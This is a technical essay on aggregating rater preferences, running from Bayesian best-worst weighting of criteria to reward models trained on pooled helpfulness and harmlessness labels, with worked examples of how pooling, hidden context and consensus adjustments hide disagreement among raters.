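Inferring a rater's weights from choices takes many conflict pairs. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options such as suppliers or building sites, usually save time by asking people directly how much more important one criterion is than another. Criteria correspond to an AI rater's objectives, and their weights also sum to one. In *Bayesian best-worst method*, Mohammadi and Rezaei (2019) applied the Dirichlet-multinomial model to such answers as an alternative to averaging people's weights, which, they point out, keeps the centre of the group but ignores the spread around it.

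### Nine answers from each person

In the best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, a student weighing six features of a mobile phone first picks the most important feature (the best) and the least important one (the worst). The student then compares the best feature with each of the others on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Finally, the student compares each feature with the worst one on the same scale. Both sets include the comparison of the best with the worst, so six features require nine comparisons, rather than the 15 needed to compare every pair.

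Each answer gives a ratio between two weights, so a student who gives functionality a 6 over customer excitement thinks functionality deserves about six times as much weight. A student's answers can contradict each other. If the same student gives functionality a 2 over brand, and brand a 2 over customer excitement, they imply a ratio of 4 rather than 6. The original method chooses the weights that minimize the largest discrepancy. It does this separately for each person, with no pooling, and analysts then average the results across the group.

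In *Best-Worst Method*, a review of the method's first ten years, Rezaei (2026) argues that comparing criteria with both the best and the worst reduces bias. Comparing everything with the best criterion tends to make people underrate the rest, while comparing everything with the worst tends to make them overrate the rest, so the two errors partly cancel. Rezaei also acknowledges that people interpret labels such as "strong importance" differently, and that the scale's ceiling of 9 compresses very strong preferences. Some of the apparent disagreement in a group may therefore come from how people interpret the labels, and some real disagreement at the extremes may be missing from the data.

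### How the answers enter the model

Write Wⱼ for person j's list of comparisons with the worst criterion, and Bⱼ for the list of comparisons with the best. As in the general model, each person's weights, wⱼ, come from Dirichlet(γm). The prior on γ is a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. Two lines replace the single one for counts:

- Wⱼ ~ Multinomial(wⱼ)
- Bⱼ ~ Multinomial(1/wⱼ), after rescaling the inverse weights to sum to one

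In the comparisons with the worst criterion, a higher number means that a criterion matters more, so the numbers should be roughly proportional to the weights. In the comparisons with the best criterion, a higher number means that a criterion matters less, so the numbers should be roughly proportional to one divided by the weights. When a person's answers are perfectly consistent, both lists give the same weights.

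With two lists per person, the posterior distribution has no simple formula, so Mohammadi and Rezaei drew samples from it with a program called JAGS. It starts from arbitrary values for all the unknowns, replaces each in turn with a random draw from its distribution given the current values of the others, and repeats this many times. The values from later passes approximate the posterior distribution. Each pass produces a value of m, a value of γ and a set of weights for every person, so a single run can be used to estimate both the group's centre and the disagreement around it.

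### What the students' answers showed

The data came from Rezaei's 2015 study, in which 50 university students weighed six features. The students had a document explaining the features and saw details of four phones, such as their price, size and weight. The table compares two sets of group weights: the average of the weights computed separately for each student, and the posterior mean of m.

| Feature | Separate weights, averaged | Bayesian group mean |
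|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 0.2467 | 0.2376 |
| Technical features | 0.2014 | 0.2052 |
| Basic requirements | 0.1945 | 0.1929 |
| Physical characteristics | 0.1623 | 0.1776 |
| Brand | 0.1277 | 0.1277 |
| Customer excitement | 0.0673 | 0.0591 |

The order is the same in both columns, and no weight differs by more than 0.016. Mohammadi and Rezaei take this closeness as evidence that the model is valid. It supports the estimate of m, but a model can estimate the centre of a group well and still be wrong about its members, as happens when a single beta distribution describes two camps. Because Mohammadi and Rezaei published neither the estimate of γ nor the students' individual weights, readers can't tell how much the students differed or how far the model pulled their weights together.

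Mohammadi and Rezaei added a credal ranking to the averages, which gives a confidence for each pair of criteria. The confidence is the share of posterior draws in which the group mean weight is higher for one criterion than for the other. Technical features outweighed basic requirements with a confidence of 0.71. Mohammadi and Rezaei suggest that this might be enough for choosing a phone but too low for some other problems.

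### Confidence in the mean and agreement among people

The confidence of 0.71 describes uncertainty about the group mean, because the calculation uses only the draws of m. It does not mean that 71% of the students put technical features ahead of basic requirements, although Mohammadi and Rezaei encourage that reading when they describe the confidence as measuring "the extent to which a group of DMs prefers one criterion" over another (DMs are decision-makers).

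A rough calculation shows that a confidence of 0.71 is compatible with an almost even split among the students. The group means for the two features differ by 0.012. If the posterior distribution of that difference is normal, a confidence of 0.71 implies a standard error of about 0.022. If all the uncertainty came from real differences between the 50 students, the gap between the two weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 across students, and only about 53% of them would favour technical features. Some of the uncertainty must come from judgement error, which would raise that share a little.

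The confidence also rises with the number of raters, even if the split of opinion stays the same. Suppose 55% of raters give safety a weight of 0.6 and 45% give it 0.4. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is just under 0.1. If we ignore judgement error, the standard error of the mean is about 0.01 with 100 raters, and the confidence that safety weighs more than helpfulness is about 0.84. With 1,000 raters, the standard error falls to 0.003 and the confidence rises above 0.99, even though 45% of the raters still give helpfulness more weight.

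The confidence that safety weighs more can be high even when most raters give helpfulness more weight. If 60 of 100 raters give safety a weight of 0.45 and 40 give it 0.65, the mean is 0.53 and the confidence is again above 0.99.

*Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (Mohammadi, 2022) extends the approach to other ways of asking about weights. In one real example, six people compared every pair among five criteria. Going by each person's own answers, five of the six gave the first criterion more weight than the second, and the model's confidence in that order was 1.00. Five of the six also gave the fourth criterion more weight than the third, but the model's confidence in that order was 0.86. The confidences differ because the mean also depends on how strongly each person prefers one criterion to the other.

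The model's estimates for the two dissenters differ from the weights their own answers implied. One dissenter's answers implied weights of 0.30 on the first criterion and 0.32 on the second. The model estimated 0.41 and 0.26, which reverses their order and moves the first weight more than three quarters of the way to the group mean. The other dissenter's answers gave the third criterion nearly three times the weight of the fourth, 0.211 against 0.074, but the model estimated almost equal weights of 0.132 and 0.122. Mohammadi cites the similarity between these results and those of two earlier methods as support for the model. That is fair for the group's weights, but both earlier methods kept the dissenters' weights almost exactly as their own answers implied.

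An analyst can also use the posterior draws to estimate what share of people would give safety more weight than helpfulness. For each draw of m and γ, the analyst generates a new rater's weights from Dirichlet(γm) and records whether safety has the larger weight. In the 55–45 example, the beta distribution with the right mean and variance has a γ of about 24, and about 54% of new raters would favour safety. That share is the same for 100 raters as for 1,000. Publishing it beside the credal ranking would require no new data.

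### Scores treated as counts

The multinomial lines treat a score of 4 as four independent events, although it is a single judgement. Mohammadi and Rezaei justify the multinomial by showing that the most probable weights are proportional to the scores, which gives the right ratios. This justifies the centre of the estimate, but not the amount of evidence the model attributes to each score, which determines how strongly the model pulls a person's weights towards the group's.

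Mohammadi applies the same treatment to point allocation, in which a person typically divides 100 points between the criteria. With γ at 20 and a group mean of 0.5, a rater who gives safety 8 points out of 10 has an estimated weight of 0.60, while one who gives it 80 out of 100 has an estimated weight of (10 + 80)/(20 + 100) = 0.75. Both raters gave safety four fifths of their points, and the estimates differ only because one rater had more points to divide.

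Estimating γ from the data makes the problem worse. Suppose half the raters give safety 60% of their points and half give it 40%. If each rater has ten points, these shares vary less than chance alone would produce in ten random trials, so the best-fitting γ is infinite and every rater's estimate moves to 0.5. If each rater has 100 points and the split is the same, chance would account for only a quarter of the variance. Matching the variance then gives a γ of 32 and estimated weights of 0.58 and 0.42 for the two groups.

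Best-worst scores have this problem too. With only two objectives, a rater answers a single question. If Ben says that safety is four times as important as helpfulness, his comparisons with the worst objective are 4 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and his comparisons with the best are 1 and 4. Each list contributes w^4 × (1 − w) to the likelihood, so together they give

w^8 × (1 − w)^2

This is the likelihood of eight safe choices in ten conflict pairs, so one answer from Ben counts as ten independent choices. An answer of 9 would count as 20 choices and an answer of 2 as six, so the model pulls moderate raters towards the mean more strongly than extreme ones. If half the raters said that safety was twice as important as helpfulness and half said the reverse, the best-fitting model would show complete agreement on a weight of 0.5.

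The artificial sample grows quickly with more criteria. In another of Mohammadi's examples, a person who compares eight criteria gives 13 distinct answers, but the scores in the two lists add up to 80, and the model treats them as 80 trials. A larger total weakens the pull towards the group and narrows the interval around the person's weights, whether or not the answers are consistent. A person with perfectly consistent answers can still have a wide interval. In the multinomial version, Ben's single answer of 4 leaves a standard deviation of 0.12 under a flat prior, although Mohammadi writes that the uncertainty is minimal when someone is fully consistent.

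Mohammadi's model for full pairwise comparisons avoids this. It rescales each column of a person's comparison table to sum to one and treats the columns as draws from a Dirichlet distribution around that person's weights. Each person has a separate concentration parameter, which rises when the columns agree, so the strength of the evidence depends on consistency instead of the size of the scores. The six-person example used this version, and the dissenters' estimated weights still moved a long way. The prior on γ can't be the main reason, because Mohammadi sets both parameters of the gamma distribution to 0.01, which puts about 96% of the prior probability on values below 1, where pooling is weak. So a better treatment of error doesn't prevent strong shrinkage when a group is small and most of its members agree.

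### Giving each camp its own mean

A single Dirichlet distribution can't represent separate camps, however well it treats the scores. Mohammadi therefore also proposes a mixture model, in which each group of people has its own mean weights and its own concentration. With two groups, the density of person j's weights is

p(wⱼ) = θⱼ × Dirichlet(wⱼ | γ₁m₁) + (1 − θⱼ) × Dirichlet(wⱼ | γ₂m₂)

where θⱼ is the probability that person j belongs to the first group. Each further group adds a term. The formula sums over the possible memberships, which spares the sampling program from drawing a group label for every person, a step that often makes the sampling unstable. The output includes each group's mean weights, and Mohammadi suggests that a moderator could use the groups in negotiations to see where opinions diverge.

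Mohammadi gives no numerical example of the mixture, but the constructed groups of raters can illustrate its possible effect. Suppose that, in the even split between weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the model has found both centres and weights hardly vary within each group. A rater who picks the safer answer in eight of ten pairs is then about 4,000 times as likely to belong to the cautious group as to the other. The mixture still shrinks estimates, but towards the mean of the rater's own group, so this rater's estimated weight is 0.80, compared with 0.75 under a single beta distribution with a well-chosen γ.

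This can exaggerate disagreement. Under the same mixture, a rater who makes six safe choices in ten has an estimated safety weight of 0.76. If the true weight is 0.6, the model has moved a moderate rater's estimate most of the way to the group that favors safety.

Mohammadi's version also gives each person a separate θ with the same symmetric prior, so before the model considers a person's answers, it treats each group as equally likely, even if one is much larger. A standard mixture instead learns what share of people belongs to each group and uses that share to classify unclear cases. With the 90 raters who have a weight of 0.3 and the ten who have a weight of 0.9, Mohammadi's version would give a rater with seven safe choices in ten an 86% probability of belonging to the minority. The correct figure, allowing for the sizes of the groups, is 41%. This version would therefore wrongly add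 people to a small group, whereas the standard model misses some of its members.

The analyst has to fix the number of groups in advance. Mohammadi mentions Bayesian nonparametric models, which infer the number from the data, as future work. For now, an analyst could fit models with one, two and three groups and compare how well each predicts judgements held back from the fitting. The smaller simulation by Vu and colleagues suggests that, with short records, this comparison may favour a single group even when distinct groups exist.

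Gargallo, Moreno-Jiménez and Salvador had already used a mixture for a public decision in 2007. According to Mohammadi, they assumed that people's pairwise comparisons contain random errors on a logarithmic scale, and represented priorities as a mixture of normal distributions to find groups with similar preferences. They applied the model to a Zaragoza city council project in online democracy, where participants considered how to divide a budget between four options. In such a decision, an average that splits the money evenly between two options could hide two groups that each want to fund only one of them.

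### Ratios, averages and outliers

To look for groups or measure disagreement, an analyst has to decide how far apart two sets of weights are. In *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (multi-criteria decision-making), Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023) argue that researchers often do this wrongly. They say that only the ratios between weights carry information, because the weights sum to one. They recommend compositional analysis, a statistical method for data such as the shares of a household's budget. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each pair of weights and calculates means and standard deviations from the results. Converting the mean log ratios back into weights gives a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. They conclude that analysts should avoid the arithmetic mean altogether.

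The approach is clearly better for measuring disagreement because a standard deviation for each pair of criteria shows which trade-offs divide a group, whereas a standard deviation for each criterion doesn't. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, five people weigh four criteria. Four of them give the third criterion more weight than the first, by a factor of 1.42 on average. The fifth gives the first criterion 3.39 times the weight of the third. The mean log ratio is −0.035, close to zero, and only the large standard deviation of 0.70 indicates the disagreement. Mohammadi and colleagues at first interpret these figures as showing that the two criteria are about equally important to the group, although none of the five people weighs them about equally.

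Mohammadi and colleagues then introduce a robust average, which reduces the influence of people whose weights are far from the rest. The dissenter's influence drops almost to zero, the mean log ratio changes to −0.35, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05. The result accurately describes only four of the five people. They recommend the ordinary geometric mean when everyone must count equally and the robust one when the majority's opinion matters more. They also suggest using the influence scores to find dissenters and discuss their views. But if a developer used the robust average to summarise raters, a small, consistent minority would have almost no effect on the weights, and the reported spread would be nearly fifteen times too small.

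Their case against the arithmetic mean is less convincing, because the right average depends on how the weights will be used. Suppose two raters give safety weights of 0.9 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75. If the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its safety and helpfulness scores, averaging the two raters' rewards always gives the same result as using a safety weight of 0.70. The Bayesian best-worst method also relies on an arithmetic mean, since the centre of a Dirichlet distribution is the arithmetic mean of the weights drawn from it.

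Log ratios also magnify differences near zero. With two objectives, the step from a safety weight of 0.01 to 0.02 is about as large on this scale as the step from 0.33 to 0.50, even though it would change hardly any of a rater's choices and the larger step could change many. An analyst who wants to know whether a disagreement affects which of two answers raters choose would do better to compare their predicted choices.

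### Measuring disagreement or negotiating it away

Rezaei counted 3,157 publications up to December 2025 that developed or applied some version of the best-worst method, and recommends the Bayesian version for combining a group's judgements under uncertainty. Researchers have used that version to rank cyber-security risks for autonomous ships and to derive what Rezaei calls consensus weights for choosing suppliers. For transparency, Rezaei asks researchers who apply the method to report the number of criteria, the scale, the best and worst criteria, and several measures of whether the answers are consistent, but does not ask for a measure of how much people differ from one another.

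Rezaei also describes a variant, Liang and colleagues' best-worst tradeoff method, that addresses a more basic problem. When people are asked whether safety is more important than helpfulness, they aren't told how much of each is at stake, and they may imagine different amounts. In the tradeoff method, they instead say how much of one criterion they would need in order to give up the best level of another. To use this with AI raters, researchers would specify the gaps in safety and helpfulness before asking the question. Differences in the answers would then be more likely to reflect different weights than different ideas of the risks involved.

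*A Consensus-Based Best–Worst Method for Linguistic Multi-Criteria Group Decision-Making* (Labella, García-Zamora and colleagues, August 2026) sets a limit on disagreement before calculating the weights. The method looks for weights that stay as close as possible to each evaluator's own comparisons while keeping the average distance between individual and group weights within that limit. In a test on a food company's choice of packaging, five evaluators weighed four criteria. The first two kept their original weights, and the table shows the weights of the other three.

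| Evaluator | Recyclability | Cost | Energy use | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, before | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.065 | 0.589 |
| Third, after | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0.576 |
| Fourth, before | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.068 | 0.462 |
| Fourth, after | 0.233 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.530 |
| Fifth, before | 0.485 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.368 |
| Fifth, after | 0.380 | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.430 |

The adjustment changed the fifth evaluator's top criterion from recyclability to carbon emissions and cut the fourth evaluator's weight on cost by 40%. The group's weights hardly changed. The rescaled geometric mean for carbon emissions rose from 0.56 to 0.58. Without the adjustment, the company would have reached almost the same result and kept an accurate record of what the fourth and fifth evaluators thought.

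In a second example, with three evaluators and five criteria, Labella and colleagues varied the limit. Each evaluator began with a different favourite criterion. When the limit was zero, all three ended with identical weights, and the third evaluator's favourite became everyone's. The first evaluator's weight on the first criterion fell from 0.45 to 0.15, as did the second evaluator's weight on the fifth. A limit of zero therefore amounts to complete pooling, although the output still has a separate row of weights for each evaluator.

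Adjusted weights look much like the estimates from partial pooling but mean something different. A posterior mean estimates what a person thinks and approaches the person's own answers as these accumulate, while a consensus weight is a proposal for what the person might accept. Even if Ben answered a hundred more questions in the same way, his weights would still have to change to meet the limit.

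Labella and colleagues present the adjusted weights as suggestions for a moderator to discuss with the evaluators, and acknowledge that the evaluators may refuse them. In that discussion, comparing the original and adjusted weights shows who differs from the group and on which criteria. If an organisation simply adopts the adjusted weights, its records no longer show the disagreement, even though the evaluators still hold their original views. The same would happen with AI raters who work separately, with no moderator and no chance to refuse a change.

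## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in a single reward model

Raters can disagree because their priorities differ or because they were answering different questions. A reward model that pools all the judgements completely can't distinguish these cases. A public dataset from Anthropic combines answers to two such questions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with tasks such as editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, and the reply they didn't choose was treated as the preferred one.

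Each comparison has a label for either helpfulness or harmlessness, so no crowdworker had to trade one off against the other. If a developer trains a single reward model on both kinds of label without marking which is which, the trade-off it learns depends partly on how many labels of each kind there are. If pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless had three times as many helpfulness labels as harmlessness labels, 75% of the labels on those pairs would favour the more helpful answer, whatever the crowdworkers thought about the balance between the two aims.

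### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects the judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the labelling instructions or the day of the week. In the paper's analysis, an answer a has a value u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z. The rater picks the answer with the higher value in each context, and the model receives only the share of contexts in which one answer beats another.

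They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. The proof relies on the fact that, under the best-fitting rewards, each answer's predicted probabilities of winning add up to the same total as its observed ones, apart from a small correction for any penalty on large rewards. A higher reward raises an answer's predicted probability of beating each rival, so the answer with the higher observed total must get the higher reward.

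The sleeping-pill request shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half the labels judge helpfulness, half judge safety, and nobody makes mistakes. The schedule beats the warning in every helpfulness comparison and loses to it in every safety comparison, so the labels on that pair split evenly. The table adds a third answer, which is either a flat refusal or a hurried schedule that is less helpful and less safe than the original.

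| Third answer | Order on helpfulness | Order on safety | Schedule's Borda count | Warning's Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Schedule, warning, refusal | Warning, refusal, schedule | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hurried schedule | Schedule, hurried schedule, warning | Warning, schedule, hurried schedule | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the data include the refusal, the fitted model predicts that raters will prefer the warning to the schedule 68% of the time, but when the data include the hurried schedule instead, it predicts that they will prefer the schedule 68% of the time. The labels comparing the schedule with the warning are the same in both cases, so the implied balance between safety and helpfulness depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

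The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that real training has few comparisons and a model that must generalise across requests, so the ranking by Borda count is only approximate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a more general description. When no single set of rewards explains the comparisons, training finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

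### Why comparisons can miss the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling may not rank answers by their average value across contexts, even when most raters agree with that ranking. In their example, 60% of raters value the first answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second answer is valued at 3 by 90% of raters and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. But the second answer wins 65% of its comparisons and the first only 60%, because 90% of raters prefer the second to the third. Training therefore ranks the second answer highest.

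They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, however many there are. Suppose the schedule is worth 0 to everyone. In one group, half the raters value the warning at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another group, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both groups split evenly between the two answers, so their data are identical, and any method that ranks the answers from those data will be wrong about at least one group.

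This proof assumes that raters never err, in which case repeating a comparison adds nothing because the choice is always the same. If raters instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so repeated choices can reveal how strong it is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that enough repeated comparisons by the same rater on the same task recover the ranking by average value, provided that β, the consistency of choice, is known and equal for everyone. The number of repetitions needed rises only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages.

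A single choice per user is not enough, even with random errors. Suppose 40% of raters prefer the schedule by 3 points of reward and 60% prefer the warning by 1.5 points. The schedule's average value is 0.3 points higher, but raters choose it only 49% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows more generally that standard training gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Repeated choices are scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare AI models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

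### The 2023 experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data to test the effect of hidden context. They first trained a reward model on the original labels, but found that the context was not really hidden, because the request indicated which objective applied. Most requests in the helpfulness data were innocuous, while crowdworkers had chosen most of those in the harmlessness data to provoke harmful responses. The model learned to score responses to innocuous requests by helpfulness and responses to the others by harmlessness.

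This helps explain an earlier result. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, but that models trained on both could learn to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models also depended less on the proportions of the two kinds. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that an assistant trained on both kinds was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

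Siththaranjan and colleagues hid the context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons for the opposite objective. The new labels were noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original crowdworkers 63% of the time when both judged the same objective. However, Bai and colleagues had found similar agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The team then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on held-out helpfulness comparisons and on 187 prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer.

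| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but scored the harmful answer higher in 47 cases, compared with seven for the harmlessness model. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training a single reward model on competing objectives is one cause of such failures. The experiment supports this for data they had to create, in which the request doesn't reveal the objective. It doesn't measure how often a model trained on Anthropic's original labels would fail.

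The artificial version is still relevant because hidden context can arise without two separate labelling tasks. If one rater takes "better" to mean safer and another takes it to mean more useful, their labels conflict on the same requests, and the request given to the model doesn't indicate which meaning applied.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and sets the probability that answer a beats answer b at

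Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to represent hidden context, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it need not shrink as the data grow.

The team measured the effect of hidden context by the explained variance, r², which is the variance of the mean scores across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an answer's scores. A value of 1 would mean that the text of the answers accounts for all the variation. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the combined data, so both detected the mixture without any labels for the objective. But their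 values differed so much on the same data that a single r² is a poor measure of how much raters disagree. The measure also doesn't distinguish between conflicting instructions, differences between raters and careless choices as causes of the spread.

Predicting a distribution didn't make the models safer by itself. When answers were scored by their means, the two versions preferred the harmful answer on 30.5% and 32.1% of the test prompts, more often than the ordinary combined model. The improvement came from a more cautious score, the first percentile of each answer's distribution. For example, if a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a safe one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the harmful answer has the higher mean. But its first percentile is −1.5, compared with 0.3 for the safe answer, so the cautious score favours the safe one.

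With this score, the mean-and-variance version preferred the harmful answer on 20.3% of prompts and the ten-score version on 13.4%. Their helpfulness accuracies were 66.4% and 66.2%, about two points below the ordinary combined model's. Safety improved substantially for a small loss in helpfulness accuracy, but the cautious score penalises any answer that divides the labels, including one that some raters found extremely useful and others pointless.

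### What the predicted spread can't show

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later questioned how to interpret the spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, they prove that when a model assumes normally distributed scores and learns only from comparisons, the data don't determine the size of the variance. For example, if two answers have mean scores of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the first has a 76% chance of winning. It has the same chance if the means are 20 and 10 and the standard deviations are 10. Adding a constant to both means doesn't change the chance either.

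This doesn't undermine the cautious choice between two answers to the same request. Stretching the scores multiplies both first percentiles by the same positive number, and shifting them adds the same amount to both, so their order stays the same. A single stretch for the whole dataset also leaves r² unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. However, raters compare answers only within a request, so each request could have its own shift and stretch without changing any predicted choice. These would change r² and any ranking of requests by how much they divide raters. A network that shares its parameters across requests restricts such changes, but the comparisons alone don't rule them out.

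Fang and colleagues show that the problem can be solved by adding two labels per answer, one for whether its score exceeds a fixed threshold and one for whether it exceeds a second. If the probability of exceeding a threshold of 0 is 84% and the probability of exceeding 1 is 50%, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. Most preference datasets lack such labels, so the researchers derived them from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. They report better reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. But each derived label comes from a single score for the answer, so it helps set the scale without adding evidence of how human raters differ.

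Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each answer doesn't record which raters hold which view. Suppose one group of raters values answers X and Y at 1 and answer Z at 0, and an equally large group has the reverse values. All three answers then have the same distribution of scores. But a conversation containing X and Y is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second, while one containing X and Z is worth 1 to each. The distributions don't show which conversation is fairer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a system judges one answer at a time, as in the experiment with Anthropic's data.

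Their alternative keeps a population of reward functions, each of which scores all the answers. The method repeatedly goes through the recorded comparisons in random order and discards the reward functions that get a comparison wrong, unless all the remaining ones do. It then makes slightly altered copies of the survivors and starts again. Because the order changes each time, different reward functions survive, including some that fit only a minority's choices. The method doesn't require data on which rater made which choice.

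On the same test, this population's average score was higher for the harmful answer on 17.6% of prompts, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.1%. Using the tenth percentile instead of the average reduced the rate to 15.0%. The cautious ten-score model still had the lowest rate among models trained on both kinds of data, at 13.4%, but the difference between that and 15.0% is only three of the 187 prompts.

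### When everyone shares a safety penalty

Pooling doesn't always weaken safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things but all subtract the same penalty, K, for each unsafe step in a sequence of actions. They prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data from the whole crowd ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one if

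K > 2L × (largest personal reward or cost for one step)

where L is the number of steps. Personal preferences can make two sequences differ by at most the amount on the right, so a larger penalty outweighs them even if a sequence has only one unsafe step. If an answer counts as a single step with a personal value between −1 and 1, the shared penalty must exceed 2.

This is compatible with the failures in the 2023 experiment because the assumptions differ. Lin and Brown's condition requires all raters, in every context, to prefer the safe answer to the unsafe one. Raters who label for helpfulness alone often prefer the unsafe answer, so mixing Anthropic's two objectives violates the condition. Ana's preferences violate it too, since she accepts some risk for a more useful answer. Raters' weights matter when some people will accept a risk and others won't, and the theorem doesn't cover those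 cases because it applies to limits that nobody will trade away.

Even when pooling preserves the preference for safety, it can erase minority preferences about everything else. Lin and Brown also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled model reproduces that group's ranking exactly. The required share depends on how far apart the group ranks the answers that people disagree about. With ten answers, a share above 60% is enough if the group always places at least five others between two disputed answers. If it ranks some disputed answers next to each other, the theorem requires more than 90%.

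These figures follow from the Borda count. In the first case, the majority ranks the two answers at least six places apart, while everyone else can rank them at most nine places apart in the opposite order. The majority therefore wins if six times its share exceeds nine times the remaining share. In simulations where the largest group supplied ten times as much data as the others, Lin and Brown found that the pooled reward still favoured safe behaviour but overrated the majority's goals.

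### A rater's weight on one task and another

Knowing which task each comparison came from allows an analyst to pool partially across tasks as well as raters. The simplest model writes the safety weight of rater j on task t as

wⱼₜ = m + aⱼ + bₜ + cⱼₜ

where m is the group mean weight. The rater term, aⱼ, is positive for someone who is more cautious than average on every task, and the task term, bₜ, is positive for a task on which everyone is more cautious. The rater-by-task term, cⱼₜ, represents what remains, such as one person's unusual caution about medicine. Partial pooling treats each set of terms as draws from a distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread from the data. Analysts usually add the terms on the log-odds scale to keep the weights between 0 and 1, but plain weights are easier to follow. A varying slope for the severity of harm works similarly, with a measured severity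 in place of the task.

The rater-by-task term can contain all the disagreement, for example when rater A is cautious about medical requests and relaxed about fiction, and rater B is the reverse.

| | Medical requests | Fiction | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rater B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Task average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rater terms and both task terms are zero, and the rater-by-task terms are 0.3 or −0.3. A model without the rater-by-task terms gives both raters a weight of 0.5 on both tasks and shows no disagreement, even though their actual weights differ by 0.6 on every request.

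More data of the same kind would not correct this. Suppose half of a large group resembles rater A and half resembles rater B, and each rater's share of safe choices equals the weight. After ten medical pairs and ten fiction pairs, each rater has made about ten safe choices out of 20. These totals have a variance of 3.2, less than the 5 expected if every rater chose the safe response with probability 0.5 on every pair. A beta model fitted to the totals would therefore estimate an infinite γ, which would mean that the raters agree completely.

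The mix of tasks also affects how cautious each rater appears. If 90% of each rater's pairs are medical, rater A makes the safe choice 74% of the time and rater B 26%, so A looks much more cautious in general. If A's pairs are still mostly medical but B's are mostly fiction, both make the safe choice 74% of the time and look equally cautious.

Fitting the beta model to each task separately reveals the disagreement. Each task then has the same even split as in the constructed example, where γ was about 1.8. But dividing the data leaves less evidence for each estimate. If a rater's 20 choices cover ten kinds of request, there are only two choices per task, and the estimate for a true weight of 0.8 averages 0.66, compared with 0.75 when there are ten choices. Shrinkage therefore tends to affect the rater-by-task terms more than the rater terms, which draw on all of a person's choices.

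Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply the same decomposition to labelling in general. They divide the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general tendencies, passing influences such as tiredness, and the match between a particular annotator and a particular item. They found evidence of all four in a dataset where several annotators judged how one sentence relates to another. An analyst who leaves out the match between annotator and item would have to count it as noise.

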